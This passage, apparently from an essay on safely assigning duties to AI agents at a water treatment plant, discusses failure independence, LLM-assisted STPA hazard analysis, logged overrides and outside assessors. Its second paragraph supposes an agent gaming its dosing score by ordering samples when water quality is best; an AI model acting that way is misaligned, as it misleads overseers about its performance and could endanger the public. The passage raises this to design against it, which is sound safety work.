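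**Independence.** Two meters of different designs can still fail together if the same technician cleans both badly on the same afternoon. Engineers can look for such connections but cannot prove they have found them all. DeBardeleben similarly concedes that his own scheme increases the number of things that must go wrong before harm occurs but doesn't guarantee that they won't.

Duties that an agent can safely be given separately may be unsafe in combination. For example, an agent at a water treatment plant might both order samples and set doses. If the managers judged its dosing by the laboratory results, it could improve its score by ordering samples when the water was at its best. They would have to judge it by samples taken on a schedule it didn't control, and reassess the whole set of duties each time they added one.

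All four conditions assume that somebody has identified how a duty could go wrong. Engineers increasingly use language models to help with this. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built such a tool for the hazard analysis method STPA and had it analyse itself. With a strong pair of models, the tool rediscovered all eight rules they had written to govern it, such as keeping a log of every model call, but with a weaker pair it rediscovered three. Engineers who had only the weaker analysis would have no way of knowing what it had missed.

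Their tool also does not produce a report for distribution until its automatic checks pass. An engineer can override this by writing down a reason, which the tool records. The water plant could handle exceptions to its own rules in the same way, so that an auditor could later see who made each exception and why.

For a duty that could make a whole town ill, an assessor from outside the company should apply the test, as at the highest safety integrity level, and have the power to refuse the assignment. The plant's managers save money if the agent passes, and they know more about the plant than anyone who might check their answers. They could describe a duty as narrower than it is, or name a junior employee as the party above the agent, creating the kind of moral crumple zone that Tomašev and colleagues warn against.
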